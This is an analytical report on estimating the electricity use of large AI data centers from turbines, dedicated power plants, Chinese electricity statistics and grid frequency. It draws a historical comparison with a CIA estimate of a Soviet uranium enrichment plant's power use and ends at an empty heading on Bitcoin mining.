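Turbine counts can go out of date quickly. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, describes three counts of Colossus 2's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, all made within about a month in 2026. Groups suing SpaceXAI in April believed there were 33 turbines, the state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May and put their capacity at about 1.3 GW.

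The state had also issued a permit for 41 permanent generators totaling 1.2 GW. None of them had arrived by May, and the turbines in the images were separate, temporary machines. Adding the permitted generators to the turbines counted in the images would have nearly doubled the estimate.

### Primary, bridging and backup supply

Turbines can be a site's main source of power, a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready, or a backup for outages, and they look much the same in all three roles. At Colossus 1 they began as a temporary supply. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the company was using temporary generators while the utility worked on the first 150 MW. When the county approved the 15 permanent turbines, the Greater Memphis Chamber described them as a secondary source for emergencies.

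That description is hard to reconcile with estimates of the site's size. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power, which would require about 480 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4, or 410 MW at 1.2. The grid can deliver 300 MW, so at full load the turbines would have to supply at least 110 MW continuously. The 12 remaining turbines can generate about 198 MW, which is enough. If they are only for emergencies, the site's IT power can't be much above 250 MW, even at the lower PUE.

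An analyst could make the opposite error at Abilene by assuming that on-site turbines supply all of the site's power. According to Cleanview, the site has a grid connection as well as turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* quotes the developer, Crusoe, as calling the turbines backup power for the data halls. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 824 MW, so an estimate based on the turbines alone would have been less than half of that.

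Even where gas is the only supply, the generators' nameplate capacity (the most they can produce under standard conditions) should exceed the load, because some machines are always in reserve or under repair and turbines produce less in hot weather. Plans for a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, include 210 gas engines totaling 700 MW. Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to power new Texas data center off the grid* reports that 13 are standby units, which leaves about 657 MW for normal use.

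The margin at Southaven was much larger. Cleanview lists 27 turbines totaling 495 MW there in late 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, the site could draw about 335 MW, so the turbines could generate nearly 50% more than that. Some of this surplus was probably for chips that had not yet arrived.

### Dedicated power in China

Many Chinese substations are indoors, so an analyst can't count their transformers. Some use gas-insulated switchgear, in which an insulating gas allows high-voltage parts to sit closer together. The size of their buildings is therefore a poor guide to their capacity, and the power lines that enter them are more useful.

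The power plants are easier to see. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes how local governments and national power companies have built substations, wind and solar farms and conventional power stations to support data-center zones. In Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, wind turbines and solar panels stand near Alibaba's and GDS's data centers.

Some power plants supply a user directly through a private line. China calls this a direct green-power connection, and national policy has promoted it since 2025, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Goldwind Science&Technology's 77MW green electricity direct connection project in Hinggan League*. A related arrangement, the integrated generation-grid-load-storage project, operates the power plant, grid supply, user and batteries as one system. One such project, for Zhongjin Data in Ulanqab, began operating in July 2025, according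 to GMT8 Press (2025). Private lines cut grid fees, according to Xinhua's *Prairie wind propels green computing power development in north China*, and this ordinary commercial purpose means that having one is not a sign of secrecy.

Media OutReach Newswire's *Hohhot hosts annual green computing power conference in Mongolia* (2026) describes a plant at Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, by the state power company Huadian, with 300 MW of wind turbines, 60 MW of solar panels and four-hour energy storage. A dedicated 41 km line carries wind power to data centers in the Horinger cluster. When the wind is strong, the storage charges and the data centers bring forward computing jobs that can run at any time. When the wind drops, the storage discharges, the public grid makes up the shortfall and the data centers postpone those jobs.

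The plant's nameplate capacity is 360 MW, but its average output must be much lower. Goldwind expects its 77 MW wind farm elsewhere in Inner Mongolia to deliver 192 million kWh a year, equivalent to about 2,500 hours at full power. Assuming the same for Huadian's wind turbines and 1,500 hours for its solar panels:

Annual output = 300 MW × 2,500 h + 60 MW × 1,500 h = 840,000 MWh

Average output = 840,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 96 MW

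China Daily (2025) reports that the cluster's data centers used 1.22 billion kWh in the first quarter of 2025, an average of about 565 MW. Huadian's plant would cover roughly a sixth of that. The cluster has more than 50 data centers, according to Global Times' *Backup to backbone*. The plant's size therefore doesn't show how much power any one of them uses, such as Huawei's, with its estimated 170 MW of IT power. Nor is it an upper limit on the load, because the grid can supply the rest.

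Comparing plants by nameplate capacity can be misleading too. In May 2026 the state company Datang opened a 500 MW solar farm to supply data centers in Zhongwei, Ningxia (pv magazine, *China Datang brings online 500 MW solar farm*, 2026). With the equivalent of 1,500 hours of full output a year, it would average 86 MW, less than Huadian's smaller but mostly wind-powered plant. Datang was also building 1.5 GW of wind turbines for the same data centers, and these turbines should produce about five times as much electricity as the solar farm.

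An analyst can work back from a dedicated plant to the load only by knowing what share of the user's electricity it provides:

Average load = average output used on site ÷ share of supply

Goldwind's wind farm provides 43.87% of the electricity at a methanol plant. The farm's average output of 22 MW implies that the plant's load is about 50 MW. An analyst who assumed a share of 80% would have estimated 27 MW.

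Plans for dedicated power can also far exceed what the installed computing needs. Envision's Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab is designed for 2 GW, but its first phase is 120 MW, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*. Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* gives a design capacity of up to 3 GW and cites SemiAnalysis' expectation that the data centers there will run largely independently of the public grid. If Envision builds the campus's wind and solar farms early, they could suggest a cluster many times larger than the one in use.

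### From a new power plant to an AI cluster

A new power plant is weak evidence of a new AI cluster, because China builds so many for other purposes. It plans to add about 200 GW of wind and solar capacity a year from 2026 to 2030, according to Global Times' *How China’s desert energy bases fuel the world’s largest renewable energy system*. That is equivalent to a hundred 2 GW plants a year. If five of those served large AI clusters, a new plant would, without other evidence, have a 5% chance of being one of them.

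Batteries would raise that chance only a little. If they were twice as common at plants built for AI as at other plants, finding them would double the odds, raising the probability to about 10%. The evidence is weak because plants that serve the grid can have batteries too. China Three Gorges' 2 GW plant in Ulanqab, for example, has a 550 MW battery system and is in the same prefecture as many data centers, but it responds to instructions from the grid.

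A private line running directly from the plant to a large industrial site is more informative. If such lines were ten times more common at plants built for AI than at other plants, finding one would raise the probability that the plant was built for AI to about 50%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent. To raise the probability much further, the analyst would need to examine the site at the other end of the line, because other industries use the same arrangement and need just as much power.

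| Rival user | Illustrative output per year | Electricity per kg | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | 500,000 tonnes | 13.5 kWh | 770 MW |
| Polysilicon factory | 100,000 tonnes | about 55 kWh | 630 MW |
| Hydrogen electrolysis plant | 100,000 tonnes | about 55 kWh | 630 MW |

The aluminium figure comes from Holingol, in eastern Inner Mongolia, where smelters use local coal and wind power. The other two are typical values. Even the owner's identity may not settle the question. Envision, which is building the Galaxy Campus, also runs an ammonia plant in Inner Mongolia on its own wind and solar power. Gerke reports that the oil company Sinopec plans a hydrogen pipeline from Ulanqab to Beijing and Tianjin.

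Available construction times suggest that a power plant often won't give earlier warning of a cluster than the data halls do, though it could still be useful when it does.

| Project | Construction time |
|---|---|
| New substation at Colossus 1 | 97 days |
| Goldwind's 77 MW wind farm | under nine months from approval |
| VNET's data halls in Ulanqab | one to two years |
| Huawei's data halls at Horinger | about two years |
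| Nuclear plant in the United States | seven to ten years |

The substation figure is the least certain and comes from *The Factory That Changed Everything*, in the newsletter Infrastructure Research. Epoch AI estimated the times for the VNET and Huawei data halls, and the nuclear figure is from Tennessee's governor, quoted in The Daily Memphian's *Colossus*. If these cases are typical, a developer can start the data hall first and still have a substation and wind farm ready when it opens. A nuclear plant takes so long to build that its construction is little evidence of which AI clusters will exist when it is finished. Coal and nuclear plants also usually feed the public grid, so their power could go to any user.

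A power plant is most informative when it supplies a single known customer that has no other source of power. Southaven is the best example, because Colossus 2 had no utility power and SpaceXAI said its data centers could not function without the turbines. The turbines' capacity therefore capped the site's load, and the increase in that capacity from 495 MW to about 1.3 GW in roughly half a year was good evidence of rapid expansion. In China, a remote plant with a private line to a half-built site could be similarly useful, particularly before the cooling equipment arrives. But if the site also had a large grid connection, the plant's capacity would not cap its load.

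The absence of a new plant is also weak evidence that no cluster is coming. Inner Mongolia and Guizhou have built so much wind and solar power that they sometimes produce more electricity than the grid can use. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) examines whether data centers could absorb this surplus, and an analyst quoted in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* suggests they could. A new cluster in such a region might need only a substation and a short line to existing plants.

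## What electricity statistics can reveal about gigawatt loads in China

China's monthly electricity statistics clearly show that its data centers are using much more power than a year ago, but they are far less useful for finding one large cluster. A gigawatt site would be too small to notice in the national total, and in the total for data centers an analyst could not tell it apart from many smaller sites. If figures for individual cities were published, the site would stand out in them.

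### Who publishes what

China's National Energy Administration (NEA) publishes national electricity consumption about three weeks after each month ends. It divides the total among agriculture, industry, services and households, and gives separate figures for a few fast-growing activities, including "internet data services". According to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026), China used 870.9 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) in October 2026, 1.6% more than a year earlier, and 8,944.2 TWh in the first ten months, up 3.7%. In all of 2025 it used 10,368.2 TWh, up 5.0%, according to China Information News (2026).

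The China Electricity Council (CEC), the power industry's association, publishes quarterly reports with forecasts. Its figures match the NEA's. Huanqiu's *中电联:预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过4亿千瓦* (2026) gives the CEC's figure for total power use in the first quarter of 2026 as 2.51 trillion kWh, up 5.2%, and Xinhua's *China's power use up 5.2% in Q1* (2026) reports the same from NEA data. Both bodies put the growth of data services in the first half of the year at 44%. This agreement is a good check against reporting errors but not independent confirmation, because the CEC presumably works from the same grid-company records.

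The National Bureau of Statistics publishes electricity generation rather than consumption, and covers only larger enterprises. Its *Energy Production in July 2026* (2026) gives 943.9 TWh for July, slightly less than a year earlier. The NEA put consumption that month at 1,040 TWh, up 1.7%, according to China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026). The gap of about 96 TWh equals the monthly use of some 160 gigawatt sites. Small generators such as rooftop solar panels probably account for much of it, so an analyst can't find a hidden load by subtracting one series from the other.

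Provincial grid companies and city statistics bureaus release more local figures, but irregularly, and occasionally for a single customer. S&P Global reports that electricity use at Huawei Cloud's data center in Gui'an, Guizhou province, rose by 56.9% in 2025. The size of the load can't be calculated from this growth rate without a starting amount.

Translators sometimes get the units wrong in Chinese electricity statistics, which are reported in units of 100 million kWh (0.1 TWh). Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026) gives national consumption for the first half of 2026 as 5.10 TWh, a thousandth of the true figure.

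The NEA also publishes generating capacity, which ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%* puts at 4,160 GW at the end of October, up 10.9% from a year earlier. That is an increase of about 410 GW, or more than a gigawatt a day. Solar panels and wind turbines made up nearly half of the total. One cluster's power supply would hardly affect the total.

### A gigawatt in the national total

Take a site with 1 GW of facility power that runs at 80% of capacity on average, the top of Epoch AI's typical range. A quarter of 90 days has 2,160 hours:

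Quarterly use = 1 GW × 0.8 × 2,160 h ≈ 1.73 TWh

This is 0.07% of the electricity China used in the first quarter of 2026. It is more useful to compare the site with the increase in consumption over a year earlier, since a new site would be part of that increase. National consumption rose by about 124 TWh, and the site would account for 1.4% of the rise.

Weather alone causes much larger changes. In October 2026 households used 108.1 TWh, 6.4% less than a year before, mainly because October 2025 had been unusually hot in eastern and central China, according to UDN's *陸10月全社會用電量 同比增長1.6%* (2026). That fall of 7.4 TWh is about 12 times what the gigawatt site would use in a month. Mysteel reported at the time that household consumption in October 2025 was 23.9% higher than a year earlier, which is an increase of about 22 TWh.

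Comparing actual consumption with a forecast does not remove this noise, because the forecasts are not accurate enough. Yicai Global's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (2026) reports that the CEC expected consumption to grow by 5–6% in the second half of the year. From July to October it grew by about 1.6%. Consumption in those four months was around 130 TWh lower than it would have been with 5% growth, a shortfall equal to the use of more than 50 one-gigawatt sites. The CEC has far better data than any outsider, so a foreign analyst's forecast is unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal one site.

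Peak demand is no better for detecting the gigawatt site, which would add only 0.8 GW. The national load reached a record 1,560 GW in August, almost 50 GW above the previous year's peak, according to SMM's *Total Electricity Consumption in August Exceeds 1 Trillion kWh Again* (2026).

### The data-services category

The NEA's category for internet data services is less than 1% of national consumption, so one site makes a much larger difference to it. Xinhua reports that the category used 22.9 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, up 44%:

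Average power = 22.9 TWh ÷ 2,160 h ≈ 10.6 GW

Yearly increase = 22.9 − 22.9 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 7.0 TWh

Equivalent number of gigawatt sites = 7.0 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 4

The increase could come from four sites of 1 GW, forty sites of 100 MW, or existing buildings filling up with servers. The figure shows that China is adding data-center load fast enough to support several frontier clusters a year, but it isn't evidence that any of these clusters exist.

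Hunan provincial government (2026) gives 49.4 TWh for the first half of the year, and etnet gives 89.2 TWh for the first ten months. The table's figures for the other periods come from subtraction.

| Period in 2026 | Electricity use (TWh) | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 22.9 | 10.6 |
| Second quarter | 26.5 | 12.1 |
| Third quarter | 29.9 | 13.5 |
| October | 9.9 | 13.3 |

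Average power rose by roughly 3 GW between the first and third quarters, though some of the increase probably came from summer cooling. The small drop in October may reflect cooler weather.

The main obstacle to detecting a gigawatt site in these figures is working out what they would have been without it. Rounding is a smaller problem, because the NEA gives the category to the nearest 0.1 TWh and a site that size would add about 0.6 TWh a month. If one had opened on 1 January 2026, the category's 44% growth in the first quarter would have been 33% without it. An analyst could have detected the site from these figures only by knowing in advance to expect 33%.

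Year-on-year growth in consumption slowed from 44% in the first half to 34.7% in October, a difference equivalent to slightly more than one gigawatt site. An analyst could easily misread the slowdown as a large cluster shutting down. It is more plausibly explained by a slower pace of openings and by higher consumption a year earlier, which makes the same absolute increase a smaller percentage.

### Why estimates of data-center electricity differ

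The data-services category covers only part of the electricity that Chinese data centers use. Its published growth rates imply consumption of about 78 TWh in 2025, but the NEA's own annual report on AI and energy puts the total for all computing centers that year at 170 TWh, according to am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度*.

This is probably because electricity statistics group customers by their main business. A telecommunications company's data center may be counted under telecommunications, a bank's under finance and a car maker's under manufacturing. A military or university cluster might also be counted outside data services. Whether a frontier cluster is included in data services may therefore depend on who holds the electricity account.

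One estimate from outside the government falls between the two. The research company Rystad Energy estimates that data centers used 1.2% of China's electricity in 2025, which comes to about 124 TWh (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*).

| Count | Electricity use in 2025 (TWh) | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| NEA data-services category | about 78 | 9 |
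| Rystad Energy | about 124 | 14 |
| NEA count of all computing centers | 170 | 19 |

The highest figure for electricity use by Chinese data centers exceeds the lowest by 92 TWh. A gigawatt site uses about 7 TWh a year at 80% load, so the gap equals the annual consumption of at least 13 such sites. An analyst who subtracted one figure from another would find a large "hidden" load that came mostly or entirely from differences in definition.

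The forecasts are even further apart. Selvaraju and colleagues at Rystad expect 289 TWh in 2030, while the NEA expects 800 TWh. Rystad counts only projects already announced and starts from a lower base. The NEA may also be allowing for growth that won't happen. The data-services category has been growing by about 41% a year, while Rystad expects 19% a year for all data centers until 2030. Unless the category is growing faster than the data centers outside it, either growth will slow sharply or Rystad's forecast is too low.

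Selvaraju and colleagues put installed capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025, which implies a fairly low average load:

Average load = 14.2 GW ÷ 32 GW ≈ 44%

The true average for the year was probably somewhat higher, since part of the capacity opened late in 2025. The result is still well below Epoch AI's 60–80%, which suggests that many Chinese buildings are partly empty or that their servers are often idle. A gigawatt site at 44% load would use only 0.95 TWh a quarter, making it nearly twice as hard to detect. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives 8.8 TWh a year for a gigawatt data center, which assumes constant full power.

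The number of clusters is only weak evidence of their size. The NEA's report lists 42 large AI computing centers at the end of 2025, each with more than 10,000 GPUs. Ten thousand chips like the B200 or the Ascend 950DT would need only about 18 MW of IT power, so the count is consistent with all 42 centers together using less than a gigawatt, or with a single center using a gigawatt.

A good inventory of individual sites would make the official statistics much more useful. An analyst could add up the expected consumption of every known data center and compare the sum with the published total, provided both used the same definition. But any error in the assumed loads would also affect the difference between the two totals. If the inventory assumed that 32 GW of capacity ran at an average load of 50% when the actual figure was 44%, it would overstate consumption by almost 2 GW.

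### Inner Mongolia and the smaller areas

Inner Mongolia is a natural place to look because it has cheap power and several of China's largest data-center clusters. Even there, a gigawatt load is small compared with the regional total. The region's larger power plants generated 405.27 TWh in the first half of 2025, according to Inner Mongolia Daily (2025). A gigawatt site would use 3.48 TWh in half a year, or 0.9% of that. The region exports much of its electricity, so the site's share of regional consumption would be larger, at 1.3% if a third of the power were exported.

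Data centers don't dominate regional growth in electricity use either. The NEA reports that computing electricity use at the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years. But Inner Mongolia was not among the five provinces the NEA named for fast-growing electricity consumption in July 2026, which were Tibet, Hainan, Guangxi, Xinjiang and Guangdong (Zhitongcaijing, 2026).

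A gigawatt load is easier to detect in statistics for a smaller grid area. State Grid's company for eastern Inner Mongolia sold 14.02 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, up 17.82%, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Grid operator in east Inner Mongolia hails more reliable, greener power supply* (2026). That 2.1 TWh increase is more than a gigawatt site would use. But the area also has aluminium smelters, and a large smelter can draw about as much power as a gigawatt site. The big data-center clusters at Horinger and Ulanqab are further west, outside this company's area.

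Local figures specific to data centers are much better evidence. All the computing centers in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, used 1.529 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, according to SMM's *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (2026). Adding a gigawatt site would have more than doubled that total. In the Gui'an New Area, data centers used 3.367 TWh in the first ten months, up 41.37%, according to ITHome's *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%，全国互联网等数据服务业用电增速超 40%*. A gigawatt site running throughout would have used 5.84 TWh.

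The table compares the site with the yearly increase in each published figure.

| Published figure | Period | Yearly increase (TWh) | Use of a 1 GW site (TWh) | Site ÷ increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, all uses | Q1 2026 | 124 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| China, data services | Q1 2026 | 7.0 | 1.73 | 0.25 |
| Eastern Inner Mongolia, grid sales | Q1 2026 | 2.1 | 1.73 | 0.8 |
| Ulanqab, data services | H1 2026 | 1.8 | 3.48 | 1.9 |
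| Zhejiang, computing centers | Q1 2026 | 0.32 | 1.73 | 5.4 |
| Gui'an, data centers | January–October 2026 | 0.99 | 5.84 | 5.9 |

Whether an analyst can detect a load depends on how much of the increase in electricity use they can explain without it. If an analyst who knew the data centers in Ulanqab could account for 80% of the growth there, the unexplained part would average about 85 MW, so a new site of roughly 100 MW could stand out. Nationally, the analyst would have to know about hundreds of sites. If half of the national increase in electricity use by data services remained unexplained, that half could include two gigawatt sites.

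A gigawatt load is detectable in the electricity statistics of a city or development zone, and it can be detectable in a province's statistics if they report data centers separately. Looking for a place whose electricity use has grown beyond what its known industry explains is an old intelligence method, and it works best in small places.

Data services in Ulanqab used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 85.2% from a year earlier, according to local statistics bureau figures cited by Caixin Global. Average power was about 0.92 GW, an increase of 0.42 GW. If the figure is complete, no new gigawatt site among the city's 84 data-center projects ran at 80% load throughout those six months, because it alone would have added 0.8 GW. Selvaraju and colleagues report that companies have secured around 10 GW of projects in areas such as Ulanqab, so most of the planned load had evidently not arrived.

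The inference has limits. A site that opened in May would add at most two months of consumption to the figures for the first half of the year. A cluster whose owner belongs to another industry might be missing from the category. A grid company's sales figures may leave out electricity that reaches a data center through a private line from a wind farm. Consumption data cannot reveal a cluster in advance, because a building uses little electricity until its servers run.

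### Revisions and missing figures

Statistical agencies often revise old figures, and a revision can create or hide an apparent load. One check is to compare the first published figure with the one implied by the next year's growth rate. Mysteel reported household consumption of 115.5 TWh for October 2025. The NEA's figures for October 2026 imply the same number:

108.1 ÷ (1 − 0.064) ≈ 115.5 TWh

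There was no large revision in this case, but the check is too coarse to rule out a small one. The NEA rounds growth rates to a tenth of a percentage point, so October's national total could have changed by about 0.4 TWh in either direction without detection, which is most of what a gigawatt site would use in the month.

The government could also hide a cluster by assigning its electricity use to another category, such as industry, which used 574.2 TWh in October. The site would add 0.1% to that. The load would still appear in the city's total consumption, but an analyst would have to rule out new factories before attributing it to a data center.

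If a city stopped publishing its data-center figures, that would be weak evidence of a secret site. If every city with such a site withheld the figure and half of the other cities did too, a missing figure would have a likelihood ratio of only 2. In practice the ratio is probably closer to 1, since most cities seem to publish these figures when they have growth to advertise. Withholding one city's figure would be less effective if the province still published its total and every other city's figure, because anyone could calculate the missing number by subtraction.

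Ireland publishes much better data. Its Central Statistics Office (2026) reports metered electricity use by data centers for every quarter since 2015. In the last quarter of 2025 they used 1,991 GWh, an average of 0.9 GW, about the same as Ulanqab's data services. A new gigawatt site would nearly double the national figure. The office published the 2025 data in July 2026, much later than the NEA would have, but analysts know which loads the figure covers.

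### Substation meters and grid frequency

The best electricity data for finding a cluster would be readings taken every few minutes from the meter at its substation, which would show when the site started and how much power it drew. In China the grid company holds these readings, and a foreign analyst would normally need a source inside the company or access to its computers to get them.

Training can also produce a distinctive pattern of electricity use. In a synchronised training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, sometimes within seconds. It also drops suddenly when the run stops. Monthly statistics average out these swings, so an analyst would need measurements taken at least several times a second to detect them.

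Grid frequency is the one fast measurement that is easy to obtain, because a small recorder plugged into a wall socket can track it. China's grid runs at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). When load exceeds generation, generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. As an illustration, suppose that losing 3 GW of generation lowers the frequency of a large grid by 0.1 hertz, and that a cluster's load swings by 200 MW:

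Response of the grid = 3 GW ÷ 0.1 Hz = 30 GW per hertz

Change in frequency = 0.2 GW ÷ 30 GW per hertz ≈ 0.007 Hz

The frequency of a large grid commonly varies by several hundredths of a hertz, so this swing would be several times smaller than that normal variation. Very fast swings would have even less effect, because the generators' spinning mass resists sudden changes in speed.

A regularly repeating swing in load would be easier to detect than a single one. If the load rose and fell every five seconds, the cycle would repeat 17,280 times a day. Averaging that many cycles would reduce random noise by a factor of about 130, enough in principle to reveal the pattern. But real training steps vary in length, and other machines also switch on and off regularly. The operator could also smooth the load with batteries or by running unnecessary calculations on waiting chips.

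Even a successful detection would not locate the cluster, because frequency is nearly the same across a synchronised grid. A recorder in Beijing might pick up the cluster's power swings without showing which province they came from. Voltage is more local, and the swings should affect it most at nearby substations. But measuring that effect would require placing a recorder near the site, and therefore already knowing roughly where the site is.

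## Earlier attempts to find hidden industry through its electricity use

Analysts can sometimes estimate a site's electricity use from the surrounding grid, without access to its meter. In April 1959 the CIA's Charles Reeves, starting from a censored picture in a magazine, estimated that a secret Soviet uranium plant was using about 1,000 MW. Later photographs suggested that his estimate was about 10% too high. Working out the amount of uranium from the power use was much harder.

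### A photograph of a control room

The plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk) in the Urals enriched uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the metal can be used in a bomb. It used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Gas containing uranium-235 passes through slightly more easily, so each barrier raises the isotope's share a little. The pumps need an enormous amount of electricity, and the CIA treated a plant's output as proportional to its power consumption.

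In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes two ways his CIA colleagues tried to measure how much electricity nuclear sites used. Economists estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted its ordinary use. Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for Boston's electricity company, tried to trace the lines that fed each site. Managers doubted that either method, or both together, would give reliable figures.

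In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the control room for the Urals grid, from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered one wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off part of the diagram. The two men did not know how large an area the diagram represented, which way was north, or whether a dot meant a switch, a transformer or a generator.

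Reeves first identified an unusually long panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm. The station had 24 small generators, and the lines leaving the panel matched a diagram of it in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications also reported that two 220 kV lines ran from the station to a substation near Sverdlovsk, so he followed them across the wall to identify the substation. Another line led from there to a power station with eight generator symbols, and a British delegation had confirmed in 1957 that the real station had eight generators. A second station had five symbols, which also matched the delegation's count. Reeves now knew what some of the symbols meant and that north was roughly to the left.

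Filling in the rest took about five months. Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four from visiting delegations and perhaps 25 local photographs. Balloon cameras had also photographed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines.

One of the most useful clues came from a Soviet book, which said that the first 220 kV line from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk instead. A balloon photograph later showed that the line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Lowenhaupt concluded that the station existed only to supply the uranium plant and another secret site near the station.

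Seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines served Verkh-Neyvinsk. At 1,000 amperes each, they could have carried nearly 2,500 MW, so counting lines would not have been enough to estimate the site's power use. Reeves also used the output of the connected power stations to calculate how electricity would flow through the network. He estimated 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, about half of what the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge used.

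An American U-2 spy plane photographed the site in July 1959. *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA account, explains that such photographs were partly meant for estimating a plant's use of electricity and cooling water, much as analysts now do for data centers. The 1959 photographs showed that Reeves's estimate was about 10% too high, which puts the true figure near 910 MW. This check was also an estimate, because nobody had read the plant's meters, and the account of it comes from the colleague who had urged Reeves to attempt his estimate. But the photographs also confirmed most of the substations he had deduced, which is very unlikely to have been luck.

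The method was less useful for identifying a site's purpose. Reeves estimated that the secret site at Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but he could not tell what it did. It turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

### From megawatts to enriched uranium

Converting power into uranium requires knowing how efficient the plant is:

Annual output = average power × hours in a year ÷ electricity per kilogram

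Diffusion plants typically needed about 600,000 kWh for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. At that rate:

Annual output = 910,000 kW × 8,760 h ÷ 600,000 kWh ≈ 13,300 kg

Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, used later Russian sources to reconstruct each plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. Verkh-Neyvinsk's capacity was about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962. His totals for the whole Soviet programme imply about 211 SWU per kilogram, so the plant could have made between 4,300 and 8,500 kg a year over that period.

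The calculation from power is therefore 1.6 to 3 times too high, even though the power estimate is good. The Soviet machines may have been less efficient than typical, or the site may have used some of its electricity for other things. Podvig's reconstruction could also be too low, though he puts the uncertainty in total Soviet enrichment work at only about 5%.

The official US estimates also seem to have been too high. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises one estimate for the whole country. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from Podvig's capacities. It assumes that capacity grew steadily between the dates he gives and that the plants made only weapon-grade uranium.

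| Total produced by | US estimate (kg) | Calculated from Podvig (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| mid-1961 | 76,000 | about 60,000 |
| mid-1966 | 285,000 (forecast) | about 180,000 |

The first US figure was about a quarter too high, and the forecast was nearly 60% too high. The forecast also depended on guesses about new construction, so inefficient machines may explain only part of the error. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965, US intelligence considered its figures for the plants' power reasonably accurate but those for their efficiency very uncertain. To measure efficiency, analysts would have needed detailed knowledge of the machines and how the Soviets ran them, which photographs and power lines could not provide.

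### The unseen move to centrifuges

Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which takes far less electricity than pumping the gas through barriers. American experts understood that another country might use centrifuges, and *Nth Power Evaluation* (Levin, Powers and Von Halle, March 1964) assessed whether countries without nuclear weapons could make them by building a centrifuge plant, openly or in secret.

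Four months later, a US intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much uranium with centrifuges. Bukharin reports that this judgement was based partly on the size of the Soviet diffusion plants. But a pilot centrifuge plant had been running at Verkh-Neyvinsk since 1957. Bukharin writes that a full industrial plant there was complete by 1964, while Podvig says it started up in three phases from 1964 to 1966. If Podvig is right, the judgement was nearly correct when the analysts made it but soon became badly wrong.

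Overlooking centrifuges as a source of uranium would have made the US production figures too low, so this mistake does not explain why they were too high. It also mattered little at first, because the pilot plant had less than 0.2% of the site's capacity. Even in 1966, on the same assumption of steady growth, centrifuges provided only about 15% of national capacity.

By the 1970s, overlooking them would have been disastrous for an estimate based on power. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that the full transition cut the electricity used for enrichment about tenfold while capacity doubled or tripled. Each kilowatt-hour therefore did 20 to 30 times as much enrichment. In 1971, by Podvig's figures, Verkh-Neyvinsk had 4.88 million SWU of centrifuge capacity and 1.3 million SWU of diffusion capacity. Suppose that an analyst knew the site's power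 exactly but assumed that every machine used diffusion:

Apparent capacity = 1.3 + 4.88 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.5 million SWU a year

True capacity = 1.3 + 4.88 ≈ 6.2 million SWU a year

The estimate would have been too low by a factor of four. Bukharin's history of the intelligence contest ends in 1970, so it does not record whether anyone made this mistake. Photographs of the buildings might not have prevented the mistake, because the Soviets installed many of the new machines inside the old diffusion halls. As the diffusion machines shut down, the drop in power consumption could have made the plant appear to be in decline.

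Replacing an AI cluster's chips can also change its output per megawatt without any sign outside, but the change is unlikely to be as large as the one from the Soviet switch to centrifuges, or to stay secret for as long. AI hardware has recently improved by about 40% a year, and at that rate a 20- to 30-fold gain would take nine or ten years. Analysts can also test commercially sold chips, whereas the Soviet Union kept its use of centrifuges secret for decades. A government that developed a much more efficient chip for its own use would be a closer parallel.

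Reeves also had advantages that an analyst studying Chinese data centers would lack. He already knew what the plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk made, and a nearby power station supplied almost only nuclear sites. A diffusion plant runs day and night at a nearly constant load, so its power use is a good guide to how much enrichment work it does. In Inner Mongolia, the same grid serves smelters, chemical plants and dozens of data centers, some of which are half empty.

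### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

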